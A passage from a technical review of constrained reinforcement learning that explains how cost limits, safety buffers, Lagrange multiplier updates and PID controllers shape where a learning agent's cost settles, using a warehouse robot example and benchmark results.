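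As a result, the network can penalise safe places close to a hazard. The robot then keeps a distance that nobody asked for and that better training may remove. Zhang and colleagues consider this a fault. To fix it, they add a penalty on the square of the violation, which takes effect at once while the multiplier is still adjusting, and they train the network towards a calculated target value for each state.

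*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a violation at any step reduces the weight of that step's reward and all later reward, as if the episode might have ended there. In the experiments, the probability of continuing after a step with cost c is e^(−kc), where k sets the strictness. With k = 0.01, a shortcut with five steps on oil multiplies the weight of all later reward by about 0.95. The user can also set a minimum, ρ, for the probability of surviving to a randomly chosen time.

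That requirement creates another boundary, but an agent well inside it still has a reason to avoid violations. Under a loose average limit, the warehouse robot could idle on the oil at no loss, but under the survival requirement, idling there would reduce the value of any deliveries still to come. Milosevic and colleagues prove that the survival probability can stay fixed while average cost grows without bound, so it can't replace a budget on total cost. They recommend the survival probability for signals such as excessive joint torque, where each step matters by itself, and ordinary cost limits for things like fuel.

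### Charging for closeness

If a cost applies only inside a hazard, a robot one centimetre from the edge incurs the same zero cost as one three metres away, so it learns about the edge only by crossing it. This matters most when the limit is zero, because any crossing then exceeds the limit.

*AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) investigated why agents trained with a cost limit of zero keep entering hazards. It tested two algorithms on Safety Gym, PPO-Lagrangian, which adds an adjustable penalty on cost to PPO, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which tries to keep every update within the limit. Average cost fell to about 0.5 when the limit was 0.5, but stayed just above zero for both algorithms when the limit was zero.

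The first experiments built a buffer into the cost limit by making it negative, which no policy can meet because costs are never negative. With a limit of −1, CPO reached zero violations, but only because it worked on cost alone, and its reward dropped sharply. PPO-Lagrangian behaved much as it had with a limit of zero, so the buffer didn't help.

They then changed the cost. One version added a cost for every step that brought the robot closer to the nearest hazard, equal to the distance it had closed. CPO quickly reached zero violations but earned little reward, while PPO-Lagrangian came close to zero and still earned a satisfactory reward. Another version also subtracted cost when the robot moved away, and it failed with both algorithms because the additions and subtractions cancel. Ignoring discounting, the total cost is the starting distance minus the final distance, so a robot can drive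 straight through a hazard and still meet the limit by finishing further away than it started.

Since no hand-made cost worked well for both algorithms, He and colleagues searched for one automatically. They represented the extra cost as a neural network with 41 parameters. Its only input was the robot's hazard sensor readings, and it could not output a negative number. They generated 50 random networks, trained both algorithms with each, kept the 10% with the fewest real violations, altered these at random and repeated the process. Once enough candidates reached zero violations, they picked the ones with the highest reward.

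The best network from the search adds a cost when the robot is next to a hazard, which recreates the buffer zone. Adding this cost to the original one brought real violations to zero for both algorithms with the Point robot, on the task used for the search and on three others with different goals or obstacles. It also worked for both with a wheeled robot. With the four-legged Doggo, only PPO-Lagrangian reached zero, and CPO never learned the task. Reward was lower than without the extra cost. A hand-made zone three times the normal size also produced zero violations, but with much less reward.

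The agents still didn't meet the limit of zero they trained with. The sum of the extra and original costs stayed above zero because the robots kept entering the area around the hazards where costs applied. They exceeded the limit much as they had before, but now in a harmless area. The original cost still mattered, because when He and colleagues kept only the extra cost, violations fell but did not reach zero.

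This is a better design than widening the zone, because a step inside the hazard incurs both costs and a step beside it incurs only one. It also depends on the limit being zero. If a step beside the oil costs 0.2 and a step on it costs 1.2, the warehouse robot could still spend about 20 steps on the oil with a limit of 25.

A designer could instead subtract a distance penalty from the reward, for example w × max(0, b − distance), where b is the width of the buffer and w sets the size of the penalty. There is then no limit to use up, but the robot will enter the buffer whenever the extra reward exceeds the penalty. If a shortcut adds 2 units of reward, the robot takes all ten shortcuts when the penalty for each is 1.5 and none when it is 2.5. A user who wants a particular amount of exposure would have to find the right w by trial and error, and might have to find it again if the value of a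 delivery changed.

### Whether the limit should be zero

*SB-TRPO* objects to positive cost limits where any cost means a catastrophe, but accepts them for things like battery use and wear. It argues that nobody considers 25 collisions acceptable. Researchers choose such a number partly because algorithms learn badly without some allowance, so the limit is both a safety requirement and a training setting. The paper estimates that an agent needs to incur a cost of about 17 to learn the hardest navigation tasks, 10 for one pushing task, and well below 1 for the velocity and circle tasks. A single limit can't suit all of these, and the usual 25 is looser than any of them needs.

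The paper tests the effect by comparing existing algorithms trained with limits of 0 and 15. On the Swimmer velocity task, the share of CPO's episodes with no violation fell from 99% to 0.1% with the higher limit, as would be expected of an agent that spends its buffer. The paper concludes that on the easier tasks the looser limit made agents less safe without much more reward, but its figures are mixed. With a wheeled robot on the Circle task, CPO's violation-free share fell from 99% to 54%, but its return rose from about 1 to 8.3, even with unsafe episodes counted as zero return.

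A limit of zero can also stop an agent from learning. In the paper's two-state example, the agent can go from the first state to a second, where one action is risky and the other is safe and earns reward. Early in training the agent sometimes picks the risky action, so going to the second state raises its cost. If the agent starts out going there 30% of the time, an algorithm that always makes the largest possible cut in cost will never make it go more often, although the best zero-cost policy always goes there and takes the safe action. Similarly, the warehouse robot might give up on the aisle beside the oil after a few clumsy early trips, before it learns to drive there safely.

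Each update in the paper's own algorithm aims for only a fraction of the largest possible cut in cost, normally 75%, and uses the remaining freedom to raise reward. In problems with finitely many states and actions, the ideal version provably converges to the lowest achievable cost and, among policies with that cost, to the highest reward. The practical version came close on the easier tasks, with no violations in 99% of episodes on Circle and in nearly all episodes on Hopper. On the harder Goal level with the Point robot, only 68% of episodes were free of violations and the average cost was 18, so the other 32% must have had an average cost of about 56. CPO was safer there, with 86% of episodes free of violations, but its average return was negative.

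No method reached zero violations on the hard tasks. The new algorithm also still has a tuning parameter. In theory, any fraction below 100% leads to the same result, but in the experiments a higher fraction gave more safety and less reward. The user therefore still has to choose between safety and reward, although the stated requirement stays at zero either way. Because violations remain, the paper recommends adding safeguards when the agent is in use.

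## Sizing the buffer while the agent is still learning

The examples so far assumed that the robot knows each policy's cost. While it is still learning, it has only estimates, and if it uses its whole limit based on an estimate that is too low, it will exceed the limit. A buffer can cover this error. Its size then depends on how much data the robot has, so the buffer shrinks as the robot learns.

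Take the robot with a cautious policy and a fast one. It knows that the cautious policy costs 5 on average, but about the fast policy it knows only that an episode can cost anything from 0 to 100. (The true average is 45.) After N fast episodes, it can calculate an upper bound on the fast policy's average cost. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, gives a bound that is correct with a probability of at least 95%:

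upper bound = measured average + 100 × √(ln 20 / 2N) ≈ measured average + 122/√N

To be safe, the robot treats this upper bound as the true cost when it decides how often to run fast. With a limit of 25, and a measured average that happens to be exactly 45, it does the following:

| Fast episodes so far | Upper bound | Share of fast episodes | True average cost | Unused part of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
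| 0 | 100 | 21% | 13.4 | 11.6 |
| 25 | 69.5 | 31% | 17.4 | 7.6 |
| 100 | 57.2 | 38% | 20.3 | 4.7 |
| 400 | 51.1 | 43% | 22.4 | 2.6 |
| 2,500 | 47.4 | 47% | 23.9 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 46.2 | 49% | 24.4 | 0.6 |

The robot starts with a buffer of almost half the limit and ends with almost none. An evaluator who saw it after 25 fast episodes might mistake this spender for a keeper, because it hasn't yet learned how much of its buffer it can spend.

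### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) extends this idea to an agent that also doesn't know the rewards or the probabilities of moving between states. Its algorithm, OptPess-LP, counts how often the agent has tried each action in each state at each step. From the count N it calculates an error margin √(Z/N), where Z grows slowly with the size of the problem and the number of episodes. It then adds a multiple of this margin to each estimated reward and cost. The inflated rewards lead the agent to try actions it has rarely tried, and the inflated costs keep it away from policies that might break the limit. In each episode, the algorithm runs the policy with the highest inflated return among those whose inflated cost is at most d.

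At the start, the inflated costs may be so high that no policy qualifies. The user therefore has to supply a policy whose average cost, c₀, is known and strictly below the limit d. The agent repeats this policy until its inflated cost drops below the midpoint between c₀ and d. By then, similar policies also qualify, and the agent can start to explore. Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023) argue in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* that when a limit applies at every step, the agent needs a known safe starting point, because without one it can't avoid unsafe actions in its first episode.

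OptPess-LP has zero violation with high probability, which means that every policy it runs has an average cost of at most d. The price is regret, the total reward lost over K episodes compared with always running the best allowed policy. Up to constants and logarithms, and leaving out a term that doesn't grow with K, the regret is at most:

H³ × √(S³AK) / (d − c₀)

for S states, A actions and H steps per episode. Because it grows with √K, the average loss per episode goes to zero. Earlier algorithms had a similar bound on regret, but their violations could also grow with √K.

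The slack of the known policy, d − c₀, limits how much the agent can experiment before it has any data. In the table, the cautious policy's slack of 20 lets the robot run fast in 21% of episodes at first. If that policy's cost were 24 instead of 5, the robot could run fast in only about 1% of episodes and would learn much more slowly. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) note in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* that the regret bounds of the safe algorithms they compare all have this slack in the denominator of the √K term, and that nobody knows whether it has to be there.

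These guarantees are very conservative in practice. One small example has 20 states, five actions, five steps per episode, a cost of at most 1 per step, and a known policy whose cost is 2.5 below the limit. At 95% confidence, the formulas make OptPess-LP run the known policy for about five million episodes before it tries anything else, even if that policy follows the same path every time. Most of these episodes are needed because the allowance for unknown transitions multiplies the error margin by 101.

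Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, reduced this allowance. Earlier methods assumed that an error about the next state could change the remaining cost by as much as H, at every step. Yu and colleagues' algorithm, DOPE+, uses the variance of the remaining cost instead, and they proved that these variances add up to at most 2H² over an episode, where the older reasoning gives H³. The bound on regret falls to:

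H^2.5 × S × √(AK) / (d − c₀)

For the small problem above, that is a tenth of the OptPess-LP bound, ignoring constants and logarithms. In a test with three states and 200,000 episodes, DOPE+ lost less reward than its predecessor DOPE, and neither broke the limit. DOPE+ could use a smaller buffer because its estimates were better.

Users who care only about the final policy can accept violations during training and apply the buffer to the result. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Li and Yang (2026) train with a slightly lower limit so that the returned policy has zero violation with high probability. Compared with allowing a small violation, this multiplies the number of episodes in their bound by H²/ζ², where H is the number of steps per episode and ζ is the furthest any policy can stay below the limit. With 1,000 steps and a limit of 25, ζ is at most 25,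 so the factor is at least 1,600.

### When safe episodes pay for unsafe ones

Without a known safe policy, some violation is hard to avoid, and its size depends on how one adds it up. Let π_k be the policy in episode k. The signed measure adds up all differences from the limit and only then replaces a negative total with zero:

signed violation = max(0, sum over k of (C(π_k) − d))

The positive-only measure, which many papers call strong or hard violation, ignores episodes below the limit:

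positive-only violation = sum over k of max(0, C(π_k) − d)

Suppose a training run uses the fast policy for 100 episodes and then the cautious policy for 100 more. With a limit of 25, the signed violation is zero, because the 100 cautious episodes, each 20 below the limit, cancel the 100 fast ones, each 20 above it. The positive-only violation is 2,000, because it counts only the fast episodes. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) points out that under the positive-only measure, an agent can't make up for large early violations by being very safe later.

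Under common training methods, an agent's cost swings above and below the limit. Yu and colleagues note that an agent can alternate between the two indefinitely and still have no signed violation. One remedy is to change how the penalty on cost adjusts. The penalty update in *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) accumulates only positive estimated violations, so unused slack in one episode doesn't offset an overshoot in another.

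Even the positive-only measure uses each policy's average cost, so a robot that flips a coin before every episode to choose between fast and cautious has no violation. If it alternated between the same two policies on a fixed schedule, it would have a violation of 20 in every fast episode, although its long-run costs would be the same.

*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) applies the positive-only measure to each step separately, so a safe step can't offset an unsafe one. Its algorithm doesn't need a known safe policy. It keeps every action as a candidate until the data show that the action exceeds the safety limit or can lead to a state with no safe way to continue. This is the opposite of a buffer, because the algorithm treats uncertain actions as safe. The total violation can grow with √K in the worst case, but it grows much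 more slowly if every unsafe action exceeds the limit by at least a fixed amount.

### Margins that shrink on a schedule

Liu, Zhou and colleagues also proposed an algorithm for users who know how much slack some policy has, but don't know which policy it is. It trains with an inner limit of d − m_k, where the margin m_k shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√k. The agent breaks the limit early in training, but the later margins add up to enough slack to cancel most of those violations. The signed violation therefore stays below a fixed number however long training lasts.

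That argument fails for the positive-only measure. Suppose the limit is 25 and episode costs alternate between 10 above and 10 below the training target. With no margin, the target is 25 and the costs alternate between 35 and 15. With a margin of 1, they alternate between 34 and 14, so the signed violation is zero, but every second episode is still 9 over the limit. Stopping these violations takes a margin of at least 10. The margin has to be as large as the error in each episode, and it can shrink only as fast as that error does.

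Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, designed an algorithm called FlexDOME around this requirement. In each episode t, it:

1. updates its estimates of rewards, costs and transitions;
2. estimates the value of the current policy's actions, with the current penalty on cost;
3. shifts the policy towards the better actions;
4. raises or lowers the penalty by comparing the estimated cost with d − m_t;
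5. runs the policy from before this update and records the results.

To damp the swings, FlexDOME also rewards the policy for staying somewhat random and discourages large penalties. Both effects fade over time.

Their analysis shows what the margin does in a single episode. Let e_t and e′_t stand for the errors that remain from limited data, unfinished training and the damping, and let g be the slack of some strictly safe policy, which the agent doesn't need to know. After an initial period:

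lost reward ≤ e_t + (H/g) × m_t

violation ≤ max(0, e′_t − m_t)

Increasing the margin reduces the violation by the same amount until the violation reaches zero, but it also raises the bound on lost reward. The slowest-shrinking error decreases like t^(−1/6), so the margin does too, with extra logarithmic factors to keep it large enough. The main theorem shows that with this margin, with high probability, the positive-only violation over T episodes is at most a constant times logarithmic factors, and the lost reward is at most of order T^(5/6). Earlier methods that also guarantee a good final policy had violation bounds of order T^(6/7) or worse.

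A margin on this schedule shrinks slowly. If it starts at 10, it is still 5 after 64 episodes and takes a million episodes to reach 1. For the two-policy robot, where each unit of buffer reduces return by 0.25, the total loss over a million episodes is about 300,000, an average of 0.3 per episode. A margin that shrinks in proportion to 1/√t would lose only about 5,000, but it would soon be smaller than the errors it has to cover.

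The theorem is less reassuring about the start of training, when the margin can be so large that no policy meets the inner limit. The proof assumes the worst possible violation in each of those episodes and includes all of these violations in the "constant". In the experiments, on random problems with 20 states, five actions and five steps, Zuo, Wang and He multiplied the theoretical margin by 0.00001 because it was too conservative. FlexDOME kept violations near zero while both rivals swung above the limit, but it lost slightly more reward than the better rival when the limit was fixed. This is good evidence for a small shrinking margin combined with damping, but not for the margin in the theorem.

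### Safe sets that grow from the edge

An agent can also keep an explicit list of what it has shown to be safe and use its experiments to extend the list. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced the best-known method, SafeOpt, for choosing a single setting such as a speed or a dose. SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the measured quantity, with an error range, for every setting, including untested ones. It also assumes that this quantity changes by at most L per unit of change in the setting. The original method keeps a value above a floor, but the same method can keep a cost below a ceiling.

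Suppose the warehouse robot has to stop within 1 metre on average, and its average stopping distance rises by at most 2 metres for each extra metre per second of speed. It starts at 0.5 m/s, which the user knows to be safe. If trials at that speed give an upper bound of 0.4 metres on the average stopping distance, 0.6 metres remain, so every speed up to 0.5 + 0.6/2 = 0.8 m/s must be safe too. The robot then tests 0.8 m/s. If the upper bound there is 0.6 metres, the safe set extends to 1.0 m/s, and so on.

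Trials at 0.2 m/s would be much less useful. Even if the robot stopped instantly at that speed, the result would certify speeds only up to 0.7 m/s. The agent learns more from samples near the edge of the safe set because they are closest to the untested settings. They are also often the most uncertain, as *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) notes for the tuning of small drones.

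SafeOpt therefore tests the most uncertain setting among those that might extend the safe set or might be the best. In simulations, Sui and colleagues compared it with a simpler rule that always picks the safe setting whose reward could be highest. The simpler rule sometimes got stuck because it never tested low-reward settings at the edge of the safe set, so on average it found worse solutions. An agent stuck in this way may have plenty of slack and look like one that keeps its buffer, although it has only failed to discover that it could go further. SafeOpt can also get stuck if the better settings lie beyond an unsafe region it can't cross.

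When actions move an agent from one state to another, the agent can enter a safe state that it has no safe way to leave. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) therefore requires that the agent can safely reach a state and return from it.

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija et al., 2024) applies the approach to whole policies. The agent learns a model of how its actions change the world and keeps track of all the models that fit the data. A policy counts as safe only if its average cost is at most d under the worst of these models. In the first stage of training, the agent ignores the task reward and runs the safe policies whose outcomes it is least sure about. In the second, it maximises reward among the safe policies. During the first stage it can behave like an aimer, since it may approach the limit to gain information without earning any more task reward.

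In tests on a pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart, ActSafe did nothing unsafe while learning. A version that used only the average model was unsafe but reached a higher final reward. On Safety Gym tasks with camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with neural networks and first allowed 200,000 steps of data collection with no penalty for unsafe behaviour. After that, ActSafe broke the limit much less than competing methods. The formal guarantee doesn't cover this version, and a user who can't allow unsafe steps at the start would have to get that data elsewhere.

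### Which part of the buffer to release

All of these methods shrink the buffer as the agent collects more data. That is reasonable for the part of the buffer that covers uncertainty about a fixed average, but a user may also want a buffer for other reasons.

For example, suppose the stopping robot's average stopping distance is exactly 1 metre at 1.2 m/s. With enough trials, SafeOpt will certify speeds very close to 1.2 m/s, because its limit applies to the average. If the distance varies evenly around the average, about half of all stops at those speeds will be longer than 1 metre, however many trials are run. If single stops can be up to 0.2 metres longer than average and none may exceed 1 metre, the user has to set the limit on the average at 0.8 metres and leave it there. The probability backoffs described earlier serve the same purpose. More data can improve the 0.2-metre estimate,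 but it doesn't make the stops vary less.

Data from inside the safe set also can't justify releasing the allowance for wrong assumptions. In this example, stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so slow trials make the robot look safer than it is. Between 0.2 and 0.5 m/s, the distance rises by only about 0.5 metres for each extra metre per second of speed. If the user took that figure for L, the first trials at 0.5 m/s would certify speeds up to 1.7 m/s, at which the robot needs 2 metres to stop. More trials at 0.5 m/s would increase confidence in the certificate without correcting it.

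Old data may also describe a robot or a floor that has since changed. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (2024) adds an allowance for change over time when estimating which new settings a sample could show to be safe. If the user can't bound a change in this way, the buffer has to stay until tests under the new conditions justify reducing it.

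A user can keep these parts separate by training with an inner limit of:

d − m_fixed − m_N

Here m_N covers statistical error and shrinks as the number of samples grows, while m_fixed covers everything else and changes only when the user changes it. With d = 25 and m_fixed = 5, the average cost of the robot in the table would rise towards 20 and stop there. Shrinking m_N is safe only if the confidence bound is valid for the way the agent uses it. The 95% in the example applies to a single check after a fixed number of episodes. A robot that recalculates the bound after every episode has many more chances to be wrong, which is one reason the Z in OptPess-LP grows with the number of episodes.

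## Training with a Lagrange multiplier and where the cost settles

Once the user has chosen a limit for training, an algorithm has to find a policy that meets it. The most common approach starts with a guess at the Lagrange multiplier λ, the price in reward for each unit of cost, and corrects the guess as the agent learns. From here on, d stands for whatever limit the algorithm receives, so for a user with a buffer it is the inner limit. Round k of training goes as follows:

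1. The agent runs its current policy π_k for a batch of episodes, and the algorithm averages their costs to estimate C(π_k).
2. The algorithm subtracts the limit d from this average.
3. It raises the multiplier if the difference is positive and lowers it if the difference is negative.
4. It changes the policy slightly to increase R(π) − λC(π).

Steps 2 and 3 together are the projected gradient update:

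λ_{k+1} = max(0, λ_k + η × (C(π_k) − d))

Here η is a step size, and the "projection" is the max, which stops the multiplier from going below zero. With η = 0.01 and a cost limit of 25, a batch with an average cost of 35 raises the multiplier by 0.1, and a batch with an average cost of 20 lowers it by 0.05.

A large multiplier λ can make the policy change too much in step 4. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) therefore divides the whole objective by 1 + λ. Reward then has a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and cost a weight of λ/(1 + λ), so when λ is 4, cost gets 80% of the weight.

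### How the update uses up slack

Suppose the warehouse robot has a cost of 20, a limit of 25 and a multiplier of 0.4. Because the cost is below the limit, the multiplier falls every round. As the penalty shrinks, more shortcuts become worth taking, and the robot's cost rises. The multiplier stops changing only when the cost equals the limit, or when the multiplier is zero and the cost is below the limit. So while the multiplier is positive, the limit works much like a thermostat set to 25. Stooke and colleagues describe the cost limit as "a setpoint which the system should maintain".

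When cost is below the limit, the multiplier falls and lets cost rise, but this effect ends when the multiplier reaches zero. A lower multiplier only reduces the penalty, so the robot incurs more cost only if that brings more reward. With a limit of 60, the robot takes its ten useful shortcuts at a cost of 50, the multiplier drops to zero, and training continues as if there were no limit. The max in the formula keeps the multiplier from becoming negative. Without it, the algorithm would start to reward the robot for standing on the oil, which would make it an aimer. The method therefore produces a spender, at least if training works well.

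When the cost limit is zero, cost can't be below it, so the Lagrange multiplier can only rise or stay where it is. It can rise too high. Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, trained teams of agents to fight battles in the video game StarCraft, with lost units as the cost. When they set the multiplier at five times the level where cost and reward have equal weight, the agents avoided combat and won no battles.

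The multiplier update also regulates only the cost figure it is given. Shmueli and Shperberg's agents learn mostly inside a world model, a learned simulator of their environment, but the algorithm sets the multiplier from costs in real episodes. If it used the simulator's cost estimates instead, and these were 5 too low, the real cost would settle around 30 when the limit was 25.

Adding up the update over K rounds shows what it guarantees. If the price never touches zero:

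average cost over the K rounds = d + (λ_K − λ_0) / (ηK)

If the multiplier starts at 0 and ends at 0.5 after 1,000 rounds with η = 0.01, the average cost is only 0.05 above the limit. If the multiplier touches zero on the way, the average can only be lower. *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues, 2024) proves a long-run version of this, in which the average cost over all rounds ends up at or below the limit. This is again the signed measure of violation, so slack in some rounds can offset overshoots in others, and the average reveals little about the one policy that the user finally runs.

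### Delay, overshoot and oscillation

The policy needs time to respond to a new price, and meanwhile the price keeps moving. A simple model shows the effect. Suppose that at a price of λ the warehouse robot would eventually settle at a cost of 50 − 50λ, so the right price for a limit of 25 is 0.5. Each round of training takes it a fifth of the way there. The price starts at zero, and η is 0.01:

| Round | Average cost | Price after the update |
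|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 38.0 | 0.79 |
| 7 | 23.0 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 16.7 | 0.66 |
| 13 | 19.1 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 24.3 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 27.7 | 0.45 |

By round 4 the multiplier is too high, but it keeps rising because the cost is still above the limit of 25. When the cost drops below the limit, the multiplier is so high that it takes many rounds to come down, and the cost falls to 16.7. The multiplier then drops too far and the cost exceeds the limit again. In this model the swings shrink until the cost settles at 25.

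If the user stopped training at round 10, the robot would have 8 units of slack and could appear to keep its safety buffer. Ten rounds later, it would exceed the same limit by almost 3 units, so the slack at round 10 would be due only to when training stopped.

Real training runs show the same pattern. Stooke and colleagues trained the four-legged Doggo robot on a button-pressing task with a cost limit of 200, and the cost and multiplier oscillated throughout training. As in the table, the multiplier lagged a quarter of a cycle behind the cost, peaking around the time the cost crossed the limit. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez et al., 2024) explains that the multiplier adds up all past violations, so it becomes large after a long period above the limit and can push the model further below the limit than the user asked for.

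A larger step size makes the multiplier respond faster but can reduce reward. In Stooke and colleagues' tests with the Doggo robot, larger steps shrank the swings until they disappeared, but the robot earned less reward, apparently because the multiplier jumped between extremes from one round to the next. Shmueli and Shperberg had similar trouble on a robot task with a tight speed limit. Their multiplier rose too slowly for the agents to meet the limit, and with a step size ten times larger the agents met it but earned less reward. Agents trained with a fixed multiplier that weighted cost and reward equally met the limit with no loss of reward, so the agents were able to comply and the problem was how the multiplier was updated.

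The policy's learning rate also affects where the cost settles. Chen and colleagues trained a simulated car with a cost limit of 10, using three ways of setting this rate and eight scalings of each. The average final cost over five runs ranged from 1.3 to 18.4. With a constant rate of 0.00025 it was 12.5, and with a rate four times higher it was 1.3, while the return was nearly the same (538 and 530). The two cars differed only in this rate, which is not a safety setting, but an evaluator could easily mistake the second car for a more cautious one.

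### Adding a controller

Engineers have long known this kind of oscillation from heating systems and motors. Their standard remedy is a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which responds to the current error, the accumulated error and the rate of change. Stooke and colleagues applied it to the multiplier:

λ_k = max(0, K_P × Δ_k + K_I × I_k + K_D × ∂_k)

- Δ_k = C(π_k) − d is the current distance from the limit.
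- I_k = max(0, I_{k−1} + Δ_k) is the running total of those distances.
- ∂_k = max(0, C(π_k) − C(π_{k−1})) is the latest increase in cost, or zero if cost fell.

The three K values are gains that the user has to choose. With K_P = K_D = 0, only the running total remains, and the formula becomes the ordinary update.

The proportional term raises the multiplier immediately when cost is too high and removes that increase as cost falls. In the warehouse model, adding K_P = 0.02 while keeping K_I at 0.01 means cost falls only to 22.8 instead of 16.7, then returns to 25 with hardly any further oscillation. Stooke and colleagues similarly found that the proportional term damped Doggo's cost oscillations at limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200, while reward stayed good.

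The derivative term raises the multiplier whenever cost is rising, even if cost is still below the limit. "Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods" reports that this removed overshoot in its experiments and slowed the approach to the limit, which it suggests is useful when someone is monitoring the system and may need to step in. The buffer this creates is only temporary. Once cost stops rising, the derivative term is zero and the integral term again brings either the cost to the limit or the multiplier to zero, so the controller changes how cost reaches the limit but not where it settles.

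It also removes slack faster, because the proportional term is negative when cost is below the limit and so lowers the multiplier immediately. Sohrabi and colleagues measured this outside reinforcement learning, in an image classifier whose layers could each keep at most 30% of their connections active. With the ordinary update, the layers ended between 5 and 28 percentage points below the limit. With a proportional-integral controller, they ended between 1.7 points below and 0.1 above, and test accuracy rose from 84.1% to 86.2%. The researchers rightly regarded the classifier's unused allowance as a defect. But a user relying on such accidental slack in a safe agent would lose it by switching to a better controller.

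It is less clear how much controllers help in practice. The appendix of *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between the PID method and an ordinary Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning. On a wheeled-robot task, the controller lowered the average cost during training from 16.7 to 13.7, but the 99th percentile of episode costs rose from 64 to 83.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, found that the PID method is sensitive to its gains and proposed a more elaborate controller that estimates how much the cost is drifting for reasons other than the multiplier and cancels that drift. The controller also starts with a loose limit, equal to the agent's current cost, and tightens it smoothly to d. On a box-pushing task with PPO, the agent's cost was above the limit for 68% of training with the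 ordinary update, 62% with PID and 42% with the new controller. FlexDOME does the reverse, starting with a strict margin and relaxing it. A loose start suits a simulator, where early violations harm nobody, but seems a bad idea on a real robot.

### Differences between algorithms

OmniSafe, a software library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, includes a case study that compares several of them on four tasks, with five random seeds each and 10 million training steps. It describes PPO-Lagrangian and CPO as "radical" because they pursued the highest rewards and had large swings in cost. It describes P3O and PCPO as "conservative", with less reward and lower cost. P3O adds a penalty when cost exceeds the limit, while PCPO takes a step towards more reward and then projects the policy back into the allowed set. The PID version of PPO-Lagrangian had much smaller extremes than the ordinary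 version.

These first impressions are useful, but they describe behaviour during training, including the early rounds when agents still perform poorly. The plots also leave out data points more than three standard deviations from the average, which could exclude some of the worst episodes. The labels don't hold on every task, either. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, compared a new method with eleven existing ones at a cost limit of 25. On the velocity task with the four-legged Ant, the "radical" CPO finished at a cost of 19.6, about as far inside the limit as PCPO, at 18.5.

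### Where cost settled in 2,480 runs

The most thorough measurements come from the March 2026 version of the study by Spoor and colleagues. It covers four navigation tasks with the Point robot (Circle, Goal, Button and Push) and four velocity tasks (Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant), all from Safety Gymnasium. Spoor and colleagues first trained PPO with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 to get the curves of return against cost described earlier, which they call empirical Pareto frontiers.

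They then chose two cost limits per task and compared three ways to set the multiplier. The first was to fix it at the value whose cost, based on the earlier runs, should match the limit. The second was the ordinary gradient update, and the third was the controller of Stooke and colleagues with the derivative term switched off. With ten seeds per setting, there were 8 × (25 + 3 × 2) × 10 = 2,480 runs of 35 million steps each. Costs are averages over the last 5% of training, or about 1,750 full-length episodes per run.

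With a limit of 25, the average costs and their standard deviations were:

| Task | Fixed multiplier | Gradient update | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 4.75 ± 3.93 | 19.94 ± 7.73 | 23.37 ± 6.63 |
| Goal | 25.48 ± 1.82 | 25.52 ± 0.56 | 30.84 ± 1.98 |
| Button | 14.11 ± 4.93 | 26.73 ± 2.30 | 24.85 ± 8.39 |
| Push | 28.05 ± 5.85 | 25.35 ± 2.37 | 20.36 ± 3.27 |
| Hopper | 6.31 ± 6.25 | 24.54 ± 6.23 | 26.56 ± 15.69 |
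| Walker2d | 2.96 ± 3.82 | 22.64 ± 5.61 | 29.82 ± 12.71 |
| HalfCheetah | 4.82 ± 2.95 | 22.26 ± 15.09 | 16.76 ± 28.28 |
| Ant | 0.52 ± 0.95 | 27.75 ± 4.96 | 18.60 ± 7.60 |

Updating the multiplier by gradient brought the average cost to within about 5 of the limit on all eight tasks, though it was over the limit on four. The mean across tasks was 24.3. With fixed multipliers, the mean was 10.9 and the task averages ranged from 0.5 to 28. So feedback from measured cost keeps agents near the limit. Without it, agents trained with a supposedly suitable multiplier often keep their costs much lower than the limit requires.

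A fixed multiplier is hard to choose, partly because the right value varies so much between tasks. Spoor and colleagues scaled the training so that a multiplier of 1 gives reward and cost equal influence on every task, but the right value for a cost limit of 25 still ranged from 0.73 on Push to 4.33 on Button. Low cost can also come from failed training. With the fixed multiplier on Ant, the cost was close to zero, but the average return was −2,602, compared with 3,387 for the gradient update.

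Circle is the most interesting exception. The fixed multiplier gave a cost of 4.75 and a return of 45.2, while the controller gave a cost of 23.4 and a return of 46.1. The agents trained with the controller used nearly the whole limit and gained about one unit of return. This small gain doesn't fit very well with the steep part of the Circle frontier below a cost of 20. Spoor and colleagues attribute small deviations of the fixed-multiplier results from the frontier to smoothing. If the results of the individual methods are right, a buffer of 15 or even 20 on this task reduces reward far less than the frontier suggests.

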